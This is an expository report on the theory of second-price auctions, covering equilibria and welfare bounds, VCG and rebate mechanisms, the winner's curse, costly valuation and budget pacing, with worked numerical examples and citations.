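Defenders of the auction usually argue that nobody would play the bad equilibria. In *Bounding the inefficiency of outcomes in generalized second price auctions*, Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2012) analyse a related auction that search engines use to sell advertising positions. They acknowledge that even the single-item Vickrey auction has bad equilibria, but consider them very artificial because a low-value bidder who overbids takes a risk for no benefit.

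Suppose the first bidder values the item at 1 and bids 11, while the second values it at 10. If the second bidder bids 0 with probability 99 percent and 10 with probability 1 percent, the first earns 0.90 on average by bidding 11 but would earn 0.99 by bidding truthfully. The second bidder's bid of 0 is just as hard to justify, since a bid of 10 would win at a profit if the first bidder ever bid less than 10. If such unexpected bids have any chance of occurring, however small, truthful bidding is better for both bidders.

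Game theorists formalise this idea as trembling-hand perfection. As *Optimistic-Conservative Bidding in Sequential Auctions* (2015) explains, each player's strategy must still be best if there is a vanishingly small chance that the others make a random move. If values are whole numbers, bids must be whole numbers up to some limit, and the random move can be any allowed bid, only truthful bidding meets this requirement. According to *Sequential Auctions of Identical Items with Budget-Constrained Bidders* (2012), trembling-hand perfection has no generally accepted definition when bids can be any amount, and theorists often study a series of games with ever finer sets of possible bids instead.

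The defence is a convincing reason not to expect sensible bidders to choose these bids in a single auction, but it is less convincing as a prediction about bidders who are already in a bad equilibrium. The first bidder loses nothing by overbidding as long as the second bids 0, and the second loses nothing by bidding 0 as long as the first bids 11, so neither bidder's results show that its bid is dominated. The report later discusses whether programs that learn from their results escape such an equilibrium.

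Bidding costs create a different problem. Blume and colleagues cite Tan and Yilankaya, who found asymmetric equilibria in which no bidder uses a dominated strategy when bidders must pay to take part. Suppose, for example, that taking part costs 1 and both bidders know that the item is worth 10 to the first and 9.5 to the second. If the second takes part and bids truthfully, the first could win at a price of 9.5, but it would gain only 0.5 before paying the cost of 1. The first therefore stays out, and the item goes to the bidder with the lower value. Neither strategy is dominated. The inefficiency is limited, however, because the first bidder would take part if its value were more than 1 above its rival's.

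### The no-overbidding assumption

To exclude the bad equilibria, researchers who calculate the price of anarchy usually assume that nobody overbids. For a single item with known values, this ensures that a bidder with the highest value wins, again provided that nobody bids at random. In equilibrium, the winning bid is at least as high as every loser's value, and without overbidding, the winner's value is at least as high as its bid. So no loser values the item more than the winner does. In the example with values of 1 and B, the first bidder can now bid no more than 1, and the second will outbid it.

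The assumption does not rule out low revenue, because A can still bid 10 while B and C bid 0. Feldman and Shabtai (2020), in *Simultaneous 2nd Price Item Auctions with No-Underbidding*, examine the opposite assumption, that nobody bids less than their value. They argue that earlier work on the price of anarchy had overlooked it, even though experiments and field data support it.

With a single item and known values, ruling out underbidding also ensures that the bidder with the highest value wins. The price is then at least every loser's value, and the winner would not accept a price above its own value. Unlike ruling out overbidding, this assumption also guarantees the seller at least the second-highest value. Either assumption removes the bad equilibrium because a bidder with a lower value can win in equilibrium only if it overbids and the bidder with the highest value underbids.

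Kroll and colleagues distinguish two ways to use the no-overbidding assumption. One is to limit the available bids so that bidders cannot overbid. The other is to allow any bid, find the equilibria, and keep only those in which nobody overbids. Kroll and colleagues prefer the second because a limit can create artificial equilibria, in which a bidder would gain by overbidding but is not allowed to.

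For a single item with private values, the two approaches give the same answer. A truthful bid always does at least as well as an overbid, so if no permitted bid would improve a bidder's result, no overbid would either. This can fail with several items. In an example from Lucier and Borodin, a bidder values one item at 2 and another at 4 but can win only one of them. A rival bids 3 for the more valuable item. Half the time, a second rival bids 6 for the less valuable item, and otherwise nobody else bids for it.

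The auctioneer in this example accepts the highest bids first and charges each winner the lowest bid that would have won. Without overbidding, the bidder can earn at most 1 on average. If it bids 5 for the less valuable item and 4 for the other, it gets the less valuable item free when nobody else wants it, earning 2. Otherwise it wins the more valuable item for 3, earning 1. Overbidding therefore raises its average to 1.5. The strategy that earns 1 is a best response if overbidding is forbidden, but not if overbidding is allowed and equilibria that involve it are excluded afterwards.

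Researchers also differ over how strictly to rule out overbidding. *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (2012) contrasts a strong condition, under which a bidder never risks a loss whatever the prices, with a weak one, which requires only that a bidder's winning bids not exceed, on average, the value of what it wins. Kroll and colleagues use a weak condition of this kind. Every equilibrium of a first-price auction without budgets satisfies the weak condition, since a bidder whose winning bids exceeded its value on average would lose money and do better to stay out. In the second-price auction, the high bidder in a non-truthful Blume–Heidhues equilibrium violates even the weak condition, because it sometimes wins with a bid above its value and never offsets this by bidding below its value.

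## When does the auction maximise welfare?

If everyone bids truthfully, a second-price sealed-bid auction maximises welfare. The highest bidder wins, and truthful bidding makes that the person who values the item most. Payments are transfers, so welfare equals the winner's value. If two bidders share the highest value, welfare is the same whichever of them wins.

Truthful bidding maximises welfare for every set of values, not only on average. Small bidding mistakes can reduce welfare only slightly. If every bid is within e of the bidder's value, the winner's value is at most 2e below the highest one, because the winner can have overbid by at most e and the bidder with the highest value can have underbid by at most e. With values of 10, 7 and 4, A is certain to win as long as every bid is less than 1.5 away from the bidder's value.

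### Welfare against revenue

In that example, a reserve price of 9 would raise the price from 7 to 9 without affecting welfare, since A would still buy. A reserve price of 11 would leave the item unsold and reduce welfare from 10 to zero. A seller who doesn't know the bidders' values cannot tell which will happen.

Suppose there are two bidders with independent values, uniform between 0 and 1, and the item is worth nothing to the seller. With a reserve price of r, average revenue is

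1/3 + r² − 4r³/3,

which is highest when r is 1/2. This reserve price raises average revenue from 1/3 to 5/12. But a quarter of the time both values are below 1/2 and nobody gets the item, so average welfare falls from 2/3 to 7/12. The bidders lose twice as much as the seller gains.

The seller would do better to find a third bidder, which would raise average revenue to 1/2 without a reserve price and increase welfare too.

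A reserve price can also increase welfare if the seller has a use for the item. If keeping it is worth 5 to the seller, selling it to somebody who values it at 4 would reduce welfare. A reserve price of 5 prevents such sales without blocking sales that would increase welfare.

### Paying for the harm to others

The second-highest bid is also the value that the other bidders lose because the winner takes part. If A stayed away, B would get the item, and the others would receive a total value of 7. With A present, they get nothing, so they lose 7, which is the price A pays. If B stayed away, A would still win, so B's presence harms nobody and B pays nothing.

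The VCG mechanism applies this calculation to any number of items. Each bidder reports a value for every package it might receive, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. For a given bidder, let R be the total value the others report for what they receive in this allocation, and let R₀ be the most they could have had without the bidder. The bidder pays R₀ − R. If the package it receives is worth v to it, it therefore earns

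v + R − R₀.

The bidder's report has no effect on R₀, so the bidder wants the auctioneer to make v + R as large as possible. The auctioneer does this if the bidder reports truthfully. For identical units, Ausubel and Milgrom give the example of a bidder that wins two units when its rivals' highest rejected bids are 12 and 11. The bidder pays 12 + 11 = 23 because its rivals would have won those two units without it.

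An efficient allocation of several items can raise very little money. In another of their examples, a government auctions two licences. Bidder 1 will pay $2 billion for the pair but nothing for one alone, while bidders 2 and 3 will each pay $2 billion for a single licence. The mechanism gives bidders 2 and 3 one licence each, which is efficient and produces welfare of $4 billion. The other bidders get $2 billion of value from this allocation, and the most they could get without bidder 2 is also $2 billion, so bidder 2 pays nothing. The same is true of bidder 3. If bidder 3 had not taken part, the government would have collected $2 billion.

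Ausubel and Milgrom consider this revenue problem enough to rule out the mechanism in most practical applications. The problem can also reduce welfare before the auction begins. Suppose that merging bidders 2 and 3 would raise the combined value of the two licences from $4 billion to $5 billion. Bidder 1 would be the merged firm's only rival, so the merged firm would pay $2 billion and earn $3 billion. The two firms earn $4 billion in total if they stay separate, so they do not merge, although merging would create $1 billion of value.

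These problems arise because bidder 1 wants both licences or neither. If it instead valued each licence separately at $1 billion, bidders 2 and 3 would each pay $1 billion.

### What if there is no seller?

Counting payments as transfers makes sense when somebody receives them. But agents may use an auction to decide who uses something they already own, such as housemates with one car or research groups with a common supercomputer. If A, B and C do this and destroy the payment of 7, their net gain is 3. Drawing lots would be better, because it requires no payment and yields an average value of 7.

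Dividing the money equally gives a losing bidder a reason to overbid, because its bid can set the price it receives a share of. B would get 7/3, or about 2.33, by bidding 7, but 3.30 by bidding 9.90. If B misjudges A's bid and bids above it, B wins an item that A values more. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (Mishra and Sharma, 2016) quotes an adviser who recommends equal division for heirs who disagree about an inheritance.

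Cavallo, in *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste* (2006), proposes a rebate that avoids this. Each of the n agents receives 1/n of the second-highest bid among the other agents' bids. A receives 4/3 because the other bids are 7 and 4. B also receives 4/3 because the other bids are 10 and 4. C receives 7/3 because the other bids are 10 and 7. The rebates return 5 of the 7 that A pays, and the group's net gain rises from 3 to 8.

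Truthful bidding remains dominant because an agent's own bid does not affect its rebate. B cannot get C's larger rebate by bidding less, because the second-highest of the other bids is 4 whatever B bids. The scheme also never pays out more than it takes in, because leaving out one bid cannot raise the second-highest bid, so each of the n rebates is at most 1/n of the price.

The amount left over is 2/n times the difference between the second- and third-highest bids, here 2/3 × 3 = 2. It shrinks quickly as the group grows. If values are independent and uniform, the average leftover is a third of the average price with three agents and about 2 percent with ten. The group has to give the leftover to an outsider or, as Cavallo suggests for groups without a central authority, publicly destroy it.

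Another rule with the same properties that treats all agents alike can sometimes leave them with more than Cavallo's rule does, although Cavallo states that none ever does. With four agents, for example, one could pay each agent 2/7 of the second-highest bid among the others minus 1/7 of the third-highest. This rule also keeps bidding truthful and never runs a deficit. If the bids are 10, 8, 0 and 0, it returns about 4.57 of the 8 paid, while Cavallo's returns 4. With bids of 10, 8, 5 and 4, however, Cavallo's rule returns 6.5 and the alternative returns 5.

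### Why the group cannot keep everything

No rebate can always return the whole payment without giving up either efficiency or the dominance of truthful bidding. *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (Laffont and Green, 1977) showed that only the mechanisms proposed by Theodore Groves have both properties. In such a mechanism, each agent makes its VCG payment and receives or pays a further sum that does not depend on its own report. Holmström later extended the result to narrower settings, including the allocation of a single item.

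The eight cases in which A, B and C each have a value of either 0 or 1 show why such sums cannot always add up to the price. The price is 1 when at least two agents have a value of 1, and 0 otherwise. Exactly two agents have a value of 1 in three of the cases, and all three do in one case. The total price across cases where an even number of agents have a value of 1, minus the total across cases where the number is odd, is therefore 3 − 1 = 2.

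We can do the same calculation for the rebates. A's rebate is the same whether A's value is 0 or 1, but changing A's value changes whether the number of bidders with value 1 is even or odd. A's rebates therefore cancel out in pairs, as do B's and C's, and the result is 0. If the rebates always added up to the price, this result would have to equal the result for the price, which is 2. The same argument works for any larger number of bidders n, where the result for the price is n − 1.

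A group that insists on keeping all the money must therefore sometimes give the item to an agent who doesn't value it most. Mishra and Sharma describe a simple way to keep the money in the group, which they credit to Green and Laffont. One agent, chosen at random, sits out and receives the price the winner pays in the auction among the others. A wins if B or C sits out, and B wins if A sits out. The average net gain is (10 + 10 + 7)/3 = 9.

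| How A, B and C share the item | Who gets it | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Auction, payment destroyed | A | 3 |
| Lottery without payments | A, B or C, with equal chances | 7 |
| Auction with Cavallo's rebate | A | 8 |
| Auction with one agent sitting out | A two times in three, otherwise B | 9 |

An allocation that is always efficient is thus not necessarily best for the group. With sitting out, the group loses on average 1/n of the difference between the two highest values, while with Cavallo's rebate it loses 2/n of the difference between the second- and third-highest. In the example both differences are 3, so the group loses twice as much with the rebate. With values of 10, 4 and 4, it would lose nothing with the rebate and 2 on average with sitting out.

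Mishra and Sharma look for better rules among those in which an agent's probability of getting the item depends only on the rank of its value. With three agents, truthful bidding and a balanced budget are compatible only if the middle agent's probability is the average of the other two. The agent with the highest value can then get the item with a probability of at most two-thirds, the same as under sitting out. Sitting out remains the best such rule for up to eight agents. For larger groups, they construct a better one. With 14 agents, it gives the item to the agent with the highest value with a probability of 99.4 percent, compared with 92.9 percent under sitting out.

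Mishra and Sharma note that a rule can be fully efficient and balance its budget if truthful bidding only has to be an equilibrium, not a dominant strategy. However, the payments in the rule they cite depend on the agents' beliefs about each other's values.

### Separate auctions held at the same time

Sellers often auction several items separately at the same time. This is much simpler than the VCG mechanism, which requires each bidder to value 1,023 packages when there are ten items. But a bidder who wants only one of two items cannot express this in two separate bids, and an equilibrium may allocate the items badly.

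Feldman and Shabtai give an example with two bidders, each of whom can use only one item. Item x is worth 2 to bidder 1 and 1 to bidder 2, while item y is worth 1 to bidder 1 and 2 to bidder 2. Bidder 1 bids 0 for x and 1 for y, and bidder 2 bids 1 for x and 0 for y. Each wins the item it likes less, pays nothing and earns 1. If either bidder outbid the other for its preferred item, it would pay 1 for something worth 2 and still earn 1. So neither gains by changing its bids, and welfare is 2 out of a possible 4.

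Welfare is at least half the highest possible level in any equilibrium without random bids, provided that extra items never reduce a bidder's value and no bidder's winning bids add up to more than the value of what it wins. The previous section showed that the guarantee fails without the second condition, even for one item. Let W be welfare in the equilibrium and W\* the highest possible welfare. Each bidder could have bid very high for the items it receives in the best allocation and zero for the rest, and would then have won those items at the highest rival bids. In equilibrium this change would not benefit the bidder, so it must already earn at least the value of those items minus those rival bids. Rival bids are no higher than the winning bids, so adding up over all bidders gives total earnings of at least W\* minus the sum of the winning bids. The winning bids add up to no more than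 W, so total earnings are at least W\* − W. Total earnings also cannot exceed W, so W is at least half of W\*.

*Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* points out that equilibria without random bids do not always exist. For bidders who know only the distribution of each other's values, the paper proves a guarantee of one quarter of the maximum welfare. The guarantee requires that values be independent between bidders and that two sets of items never be worth more together than separately. When items are worth more together, a bidder may win and pay for some of them but miss the one that would have made them useful.

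Kroll and colleagues nevertheless prove that half is guaranteed even for such items, and even if bidders randomise, as long as they know each other's values. Earlier work had found examples where the guaranteed share shrinks as the number of items grows. The results seem to differ because the researchers allow different departures from equilibrium. Kroll and colleagues let a bidder consider any bid, so one who needs a complete set can bid enormous amounts on every item in it, almost certainly win the set, and pay its rivals' bids.

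### What if nobody underbids?

In Feldman and Shabtai's example, bidder 1 bids nothing for x although x would add 1 to the value of what it wins. They call this underbidding, and argue that bidding 1 would be at least as good given that bidder 1 has won y. Ruling out underbidding excludes this equilibrium but not every bad one. If each bidder values its preferred item at 3 and the other at 2, both can, in equilibrium, bid 1 for their preferred item and 2 for the other. Each again wins the item it values less, so welfare is 4 out of a possible 6.

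Welfare W can fall to two thirds of the maximum W\*, but no lower, if nobody overbids or underbids and each extra item adds no more value than it would have added to a smaller collection. When a bidder loses an item that they would receive in the welfare-maximising allocation, their bid is at least the value the item would have added, and the winner pays at least that bid. Summing over all such items gives the seller revenue of at least W\* − W. The bidders' total earnings are also at least W\* − W, as before. Revenue and earnings add up to W, so W is at least 2(W\* − W), and therefore at least two thirds of W\*.

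If bidders do not lose money overall, revenue cannot exceed W, so revenue alone guarantees half the maximum welfare. This argument does not need the no-overbidding assumption or independent values. For items that are worth more together than separately, however, Feldman and Shabtai have to apply the no-underbidding condition to whole sets of items. Both versions of the condition also depend on what the bidder wins, which the bidder may not know when bidding.

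### Bidders with limited budgets

Suppose one bidder values an item at 100 but has only 5 to spend, while another values it at 20 and has 20 to spend. Giving the item to the first bidder maximises welfare, but no ordinary auction will do this, because the second can always outbid the first. Every such auction therefore compares badly with the maximum welfare of 100, since it achieves only 20 when the second bidder wins.

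Researchers therefore often use liquid welfare, which counts each bidder's value only up to its budget. In this example, it is 5 if the first bidder gets the item and 20 if the second does. Azar, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Liquid Price of Anarchy*, credit the measure to Dobzinski and Paes Leme and explain that it equals the most that a seller who knew all the values and budgets could extract. They also think it reasonable to favor participants who can invest more. That may suit an advertising market, but it is harder to defend for a shared public resource, where a small budget does not mean a user's need is small.

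When the outcome is random, the cap can apply to a bidder's average value or to the value in each outcome. A bidder with a value of 10 and a budget of 5 who wins half the time has an average value of 5. Kroll and colleagues cap this average, which leaves it at 5. Azar and colleagues cap the value in each outcome before averaging, which gives 2.5. By Azar and colleagues' measure, the price of anarchy is 2 for both first- and second-price auctions held simultaneously, if bids are not random and a fixed rule breaks ties. If ties are broken at random, the price of anarchy can grow in proportion to the number of bidders.

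In September 2026, Kroll and colleagues published exact bounds for a range of auctions in which budgets limit average spending. The bounds cover equilibria with random bids, even if the bids are correlated.

| Auction | Price of anarchy without budgets | With budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous first-price | 1.582 | 2.188 |
| Simultaneous second-price | 2 | 2 |
| Simultaneous all-pay | 2 | 3 |
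| Uniform price for identical units | 2.188 | 2.188 |
| Generalised second-price | 2.310 | 2.582 |

In an all-pay auction, losers pay their bids too. A uniform-price auction charges every winner the highest losing bid for each unit, and search engines use the generalised second-price auction to sell advertising positions. The result for simultaneous second-price auctions assumes only that extra items never reduce a bidder's value, while the results for the other formats restrict values more tightly.

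Simultaneous second-price auctions thus guarantee half of the best possible liquid welfare, whether or not bidders have budgets. For first-price auctions, budgets reduce the guaranteed share from about 63 percent to 46 percent, which is below the second-price guarantee. But the second-price guarantee, like those for the uniform-price and generalised second-price auctions, holds only for equilibria in which bidders do not overbid on average. The first-price guarantee does not require this condition.

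## When does truthful bidding stop being best?

The dominance proof assumes that a bidder knows its value v, earns v − m if it wins at price m, and earns zero if it loses. The bidder is then indifferent between winning and losing at a price of v. If something else changes this break-even price, the bidder should bid the new one. For example, a bidder that values a slot at 10 and must pay a fixed penalty of 2 if it loses should bid 12. This is still a dominant strategy because the bidder can calculate the break-even price without knowing anything about its rivals. Dominance fails when that price depends on what the rivals know or do.

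### A cautious bidder that is unsure of its value

A cautious bidder that is unsure what an item is worth to it should bid less than the item's average value, and how much less depends on its circumstances. Suppose the item is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, and the bidder starts with 10 and wants to maximise the average square root of its final wealth, a common way to model caution. If it loses, it still has 10. If it wins at price p, it is equally likely to end up with 10 − p or 20 − p. Winning and losing are equally good for it when p is 4.375, so it should bid 4.375, which is less than the average value of 5.

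This bid is dominant because the bidder prefers to pay m and take the gamble if m is below 4.375, and prefers to keep its money if m is higher. Sandholm (2000), in *Issues in Computational Vickrey Auctions*, lists "untruthful bidding under valuation uncertainty" among the auction's limitations. The bid is untruthful only if the bidder's value means the average of 0 and 10, which is 5. But welfare measured by average values can be lower, since a rival who is certain that the item is worth 4.5 to it will outbid this bidder.

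The argument for truthful bidding holds only if the rivals know nothing useful about what the item is worth to this bidder. If they do know something useful, their highest bid, m, is evidence of that worth as well as the price the bidder would pay for winning.

### Shared values and the winner's curse

In the wallet game, two bidders compete for an item that is worth the same to both. Each sees a private signal drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the item is worth the sum of the two signals. This is like bidding for the combined contents of two wallets when each bidder has looked only in their own.

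A bidder can lose money by bidding its own estimate of the item's worth, even though that bid looks truthful. Suppose the item is worth the sum of two bidders' signals, and each bidder bids its own signal plus 0.5, the average of the other's signal. A bidder with a signal of 0.2 then bids 0.7. It wins only when the other signal is below 0.2, and in those cases the other signal averages 0.1, not 0.5. If the other signal is y, the item is worth 0.2 + y and the price is y + 0.5, so the bidder loses 0.3 every time it wins.

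A bidder tends to win when its rivals have seen bad news, so an estimate that is right on average is too high when the bidder wins. This is called the winner's curse. The dominance proof fails at its first step, which holds the bidder's value v fixed while the highest rival bid m varies, because here a low m is evidence that the item is worth less.

In the symmetric equilibrium, each bidder bids twice its signal, so a signal of 0.2 leads to a bid of 0.4. Suppose a bidder has signal x and its rival has signal y and bids 2y. Winning then earns the bidder x + y − 2y = x − y, which is positive only if y is below x. A bid of 2x wins in exactly those cases, so it is a best response. Each bidder bids as if the other's signal were the same as its own, because a small change in its bid matters only when the two bids are nearly tied.

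Each bidder earns 1/6 on average in this equilibrium, but only 1/12 if both naively add 0.5 to their signals. The average price is 2/3 in equilibrium and 5/6 with the naive bids. Welfare is the same in both cases because the item is worth the same to either bidder, so the winner's curse only moves money from the bidders to the seller.

Avery and Kagel (1997), in *Second-Price Auctions with Asymmetric Payoffs*, point out that neither bidder in this equilibrium would want to change its bid after learning the other's signal. The winner never loses money, so attitudes to risk don't matter. With three or more bidders, the winner may lose money if the lowest signals are very low.

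The number of rivals matters too, although a bidder with a private value can ignore it. If the item is worth the average of n bidders' signals, the symmetric equilibrium bid is (n + 2)x/(2n), where x is the bidder's own signal. A bidder with a signal of 0.8 bids 0.8 against one rival but only 0.48 against nine, because narrowly beating nine rivals implies a lower average signal among them than narrowly beating one.

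### Why an equilibrium bid is a weaker recommendation

Bidding 2x is an equilibrium strategy in the wallet game, but it is not dominant. Against a naive rival who bids y + 0.5, winning earns x − 0.5 whatever y is. A bidder with a signal of 0.6 does best by bidding more than 1.5, which always wins and earns 0.1. The equilibrium bid of 1.2 wins only 70 percent of the time and earns 0.07 on average. A bidder with a signal of 0.4 does best by never winning, but the equilibrium bid of 0.8 sometimes wins, at a loss of 0.1.

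There are also infinitely many asymmetric equilibria. Avery and Kagel describe a family in which a bidder with signal x bids x + f(x) and the other, with signal y, bids y + f⁻¹(y), where f is an increasing function and f⁻¹ is its inverse. If f(x) is x², for example, the first bidder bids 0.24 with a signal of 0.2, while the second bids about 0.65 with the same signal. Each strategy is a best response to the other, so a bidder has to know which equilibrium it is in and which role it has.

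*Almost common value auctions and discontinuous equilibria* (Umbhauer, 2015) adds equilibria in which bids jump at certain signals. In one, a bidder always bids naively, adding 0.5 to its signal. The other bids its signal if this is at most 0.5, and its signal plus 1 otherwise. Umbhauer suggests that two naive bidders could reach this equilibrium if one learned faster than the other. The fast learner adapts to the naive bids, after which the slow learner has no reason to change. The slow learner earns 1/4 on average and the fast learner 1/8, because the slow learner gets the item cheaply whenever the fast learner has a low signal.

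A small advantage for one bidder can also reduce the seller's revenue. Suppose the item is worth slightly more to one bidder, by an amount K that both know. Avery and Kagel show, following Bikhchandani, that if bids rise smoothly with signals, the same bidder must always win in equilibrium. Otherwise the two bids would be equal at some pair of signals. If that common bid were below the item's value to the advantaged bidder, that bidder would want to bid more. If it were not, it would be above the item's value to the other bidder, who would want to bid less. In equilibria where the advantaged bidder always wins, the average price in the wallet game drops from 2/3 to at most 1/2 + K, however small K is.

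Avery and Kagel's student bidders did not behave like this. Their signals ranged from $1 to $4, and the advantage was $1. In equilibrium, an advantaged bidder should bid at least $3 more than a disadvantaged one with the same signal, but the difference was only slightly above $1. The disadvantaged bidders bid too much and lost money on average. Bidders also suffered from the winner's curse when nobody had an advantage, and experience brought them only a little closer to equilibrium.

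Umbhauer's equilibria with jumps offer a partial explanation, because both bidders can win in them and the average price can reach 0.65 when K is close to zero. But nobody loses money in these equilibria, so they cannot explain the losses of the disadvantaged bidders.

A seller that controls what bidders know can exploit the same weakness even when each bidder has its own separate value. For example, an advertising platform may know more than advertisers do about how much showing an advert to a particular user is worth to each of them. In *Private Private Information in Second-Price Auction*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) let the seller choose the signals that bidders receive about their values, provided that no bidder's signal reveals anything about another's. They construct signals for which there is an equilibrium where each bidder bids its signal. The bidder with the highest signal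 wins and is always a bidder that values the item most, so the allocation is efficient. Given everyone's signals, the winner's expected value equals the second-highest signal, which is the price it pays, so bidders earn nothing on average.

Bidders may be indifferent between several bids in this equilibrium, which makes it unstable. Liu and colleagues show that a small change to the signals makes each bidder's equilibrium bid its only best response while leaving the seller almost all the gains.

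### When finding out the value costs something

Suppose again that an item is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, but that a risk-neutral bidder can pay 1 to find out which before bidding. If it doesn't pay, it should bid the average value of 5. If it does, it should bid the value it learns. The table shows its average gain after subtracting any cost of finding out.

| Highest rival bid m | Without finding out | After finding out |
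|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | −0.5 |

Finding out is worthwhile only if m is between 2 and 8. When m is 0.5, the information saves the bidder from paying 0.5 for a worthless item half the time, which isn't worth 1. When m is 9, the bidder gains only 1 if the item turns out to be valuable, which happens half the time, so the information isn't worth 1 in this case either.

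Truthful bidding is still dominant given what the bidder knows when it bids, but the proof doesn't cover the earlier decision about how much to find out. That decision depends on m, so the bidder has to guess how its rivals will bid, which is the effort Vickrey thought his rule would save. Sandholm calls this guessing counterspeculation and argues that it makes the auction less suitable for computational agents that have to work out what a task is worth. A delivery company, for example, may have to solve a hard routing problem to see how a new job would fit into its schedule.

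An ascending clock auction reduces the guesswork. In the example, the bidder can wait until the price reaches 2 and pay to learn its value only if its rival is still bidding. This does as well as knowing m in advance, unless m is above 8, so the ascending and sealed-bid formats are no longer equivalent, even though values are private. The seller can also offer the item to one bidder at a time at a fixed price, since a bidder who sees the price can tell whether learning its value is worthwhile. Larson and Sandholm explain in *Miscomputing Ratio* that *Optimal auction design for agents with hard valuation problems* treats the choice of format in this way. The goal is to get the right agents to think for the right amount of time.

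Larson and Sandholm measure how much welfare is lost when agents choose how much to compute. Their miscomputing ratio resembles the price of anarchy. The numerator is welfare when a controller with full information decides what each agent computes but the agents choose their own bids. The denominator is welfare in the worst equilibrium when agents choose both their computing and their bids.

If computing is free until a deadline, every agent works on its own valuation until time runs out and then bids the result. The item goes to the agent with the highest computed value, so the ratio is 1 if welfare includes the seller's revenue. If only the bidders' gains count, the ratio has no upper limit. Suppose two agents compute values of 10 and 9.9. The first wins, pays 9.9 and gains 0.1. A controller would have stopped the second agent from computing and therefore from bidding, so the first would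 have paid nothing and gained 10. The ratio is therefore 100, and it grows as the two values get closer.

Charging for computing can help. With a fee of 0.05, the first agent gains by computing, regardless of what the second does. The second would lose the auction and waste its fee, so it does not compute. The first agent then earns 9.95, as it would under a controller. Larson and Sandholm conclude that a small constant fee can be enough and that the designer doesn't need to know anything about how the agents compute.

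This is too optimistic, because the fee must also be smaller than the difference between the two values. With a fee of 0.2, only the second agent computes in another equilibrium. In yet another, both choose at random whether to compute and neither earns anything on average, so the ratio is again unlimited. A designer who doesn't know the values cannot be sure that a fee is small enough.

Fees have another disadvantage. In earlier work that Larson and Sandholm cite, agents that can compute for free until a deadline have a dominant strategy of working only on their own valuations. When computing is costly, in some equilibria an agent spends some of its effort working out what the item is worth to a rival.

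Even a tiny cost of submitting a bid can lower the price the seller receives. In an example from *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical* (Rothkopf, 2007), one bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 10 and the other's is uniform between 5 and 10. The first bidder cannot expect to win when its value is below 5, so it won't pay anything to bid. The item still goes to the bidder who values it most, but the average price falls from 4.58 to 3.33 because the first bidder no longer submits the losing bids below 5 that would have set the price.

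### Related items sold in sequence

When several items are sold one after another, winning one can change how much the next is worth to the bidder, and a bidder who loses one may still gain from a later one. The proof that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy includes only the gain from the current item.

Suppose a customer auctions two delivery jobs, one after the other, to two firms. The lowest bid wins, and the customer pays the winner the second-lowest bid. The table shows each firm's costs, which both firms know.

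| | Job 1 only | Job 2 only | Both jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Firm 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The cheapest solution is for firm 1 to do both jobs at a cost of 2, because its van passes the second pickup on the way. But if each firm bids its cost for each job separately, firm 2 gets job 1 and firm 1 gets job 2, at a total cost of 2.5.

Firm 1 can do better by looking ahead. If it already has job 1, job 2 adds nothing to its costs, so it can bid zero and receive firm 2's bid of 1.5. If firm 2 has job 1, each firm can add job 2 at a cost of 1, so neither makes a profit on it. Winning job 1 is therefore worth an extra 1.5 to firm 1, so it should bid 0.5 for job 1 instead of 2. It then wins both jobs, receives 3 and makes a profit of 1.

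Looking ahead thus restores the efficient allocation, but firm 1's bid of 0.5 is an equilibrium bid, which is right only if firm 2 will bid 1.5 for job 2. If a third firm were going to bid 0.4 for job 2, winning job 1 would bring firm 1 a later profit of only 0.4, and firm 1 should bid 1.6 for job 1. Sandholm lists both inefficient allocation and untruthful bidding in such sequences as limitations of the auction. With many items, an agent may also be unable to compute every way the later auctions could go.

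The same difficulty arises when a buyer needs only one of several items. Rothkopf borrows an example from Juda in which Alice needs a ton of sand before Wednesday and values it at $1,000. She can bid in a second-price auction on Monday and another on Tuesday. If she is sure she could buy the sand for $600 on Tuesday, she should bid $600 on Monday, and if Tuesday's price will be $900, she should bid $900. Her best bid on Monday therefore depends on how much competition she expects on Tuesday. Vickrey's rule for two items sold in succession gives an equilibrium solution to this problem when the bidders are alike.

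Bidders who need a combination of items face the opposite risk. An agent that needs both a processor and memory may pay for the first and then fail to get the second. *Sequential Auctions for the Allocation of Resources with Complementarities* (Boutilier, Goldszmidt and Sabata) studies agents that bid for such resources one at a time rather than in bundles. In repeated sales, winning may be the only way to learn what an item is worth, which gives bidders another reason to bid more than its current expected value.

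### Budgets and pacing

A budget limit causes a bidder little difficulty when only one item is for sale. Rothkopf once advised a bidder who valued a spectrum licence at $85 million but could finance only $65 million. If this had been a second-price sealed-bid auction, bidding $65 million would have been a dominant strategy, since the bidder would want the licence at any price it could afford. But the budget limit can reduce welfare, because a richer rival with a lower value may win. Rothkopf notes that the seller cannot detect this problem from past bids, which look the same whether a bidder was limited by its budget or by its value for the item.

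A budget that has to last for many rounds is harder to manage. Suppose a bidder values the item in each round at 10, m is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and the bidder has 1,250 to spend over 1,000 rounds. If it bids truthfully, it wins every round and pays 5 on average, so its money runs out after about 250 rounds and it earns about 1,250. If it bids 5 instead, it wins half the rounds at an average price of 2.5, so its money lasts to the end and it earns about 3,750.

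Winning now uses up money that could buy something better later, a cost that the expression v − m leaves out. If an extra unit of money would earn λ in other rounds, spending m really costs (1 + λ)m, so the bidder should want to win only when m is below

v/(1 + λ).

It can do this by bidding that amount. Scaling down all bids by a common factor is called pacing. In the example, λ is 1 and the factor is one half. If values varied between rounds, the bidder would bid 5 for an item worth 10 and 2 for an item worth 4, and so win only items worth at least twice their price.

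If the bidder knew λ and its bids did not affect later prices, this bid would be best for any m in the current round. But λ depends on what rivals will bid in the other rounds. If all their bids fell by half, the bidder in the example should lower its own bid from 5 to about 3.5, because its money would buy more in rounds with very low prices. A bidder that doesn't know the pattern of prices can adjust the factor as it goes, lowering its bids when it is spending too fast and raising them when too slowly.

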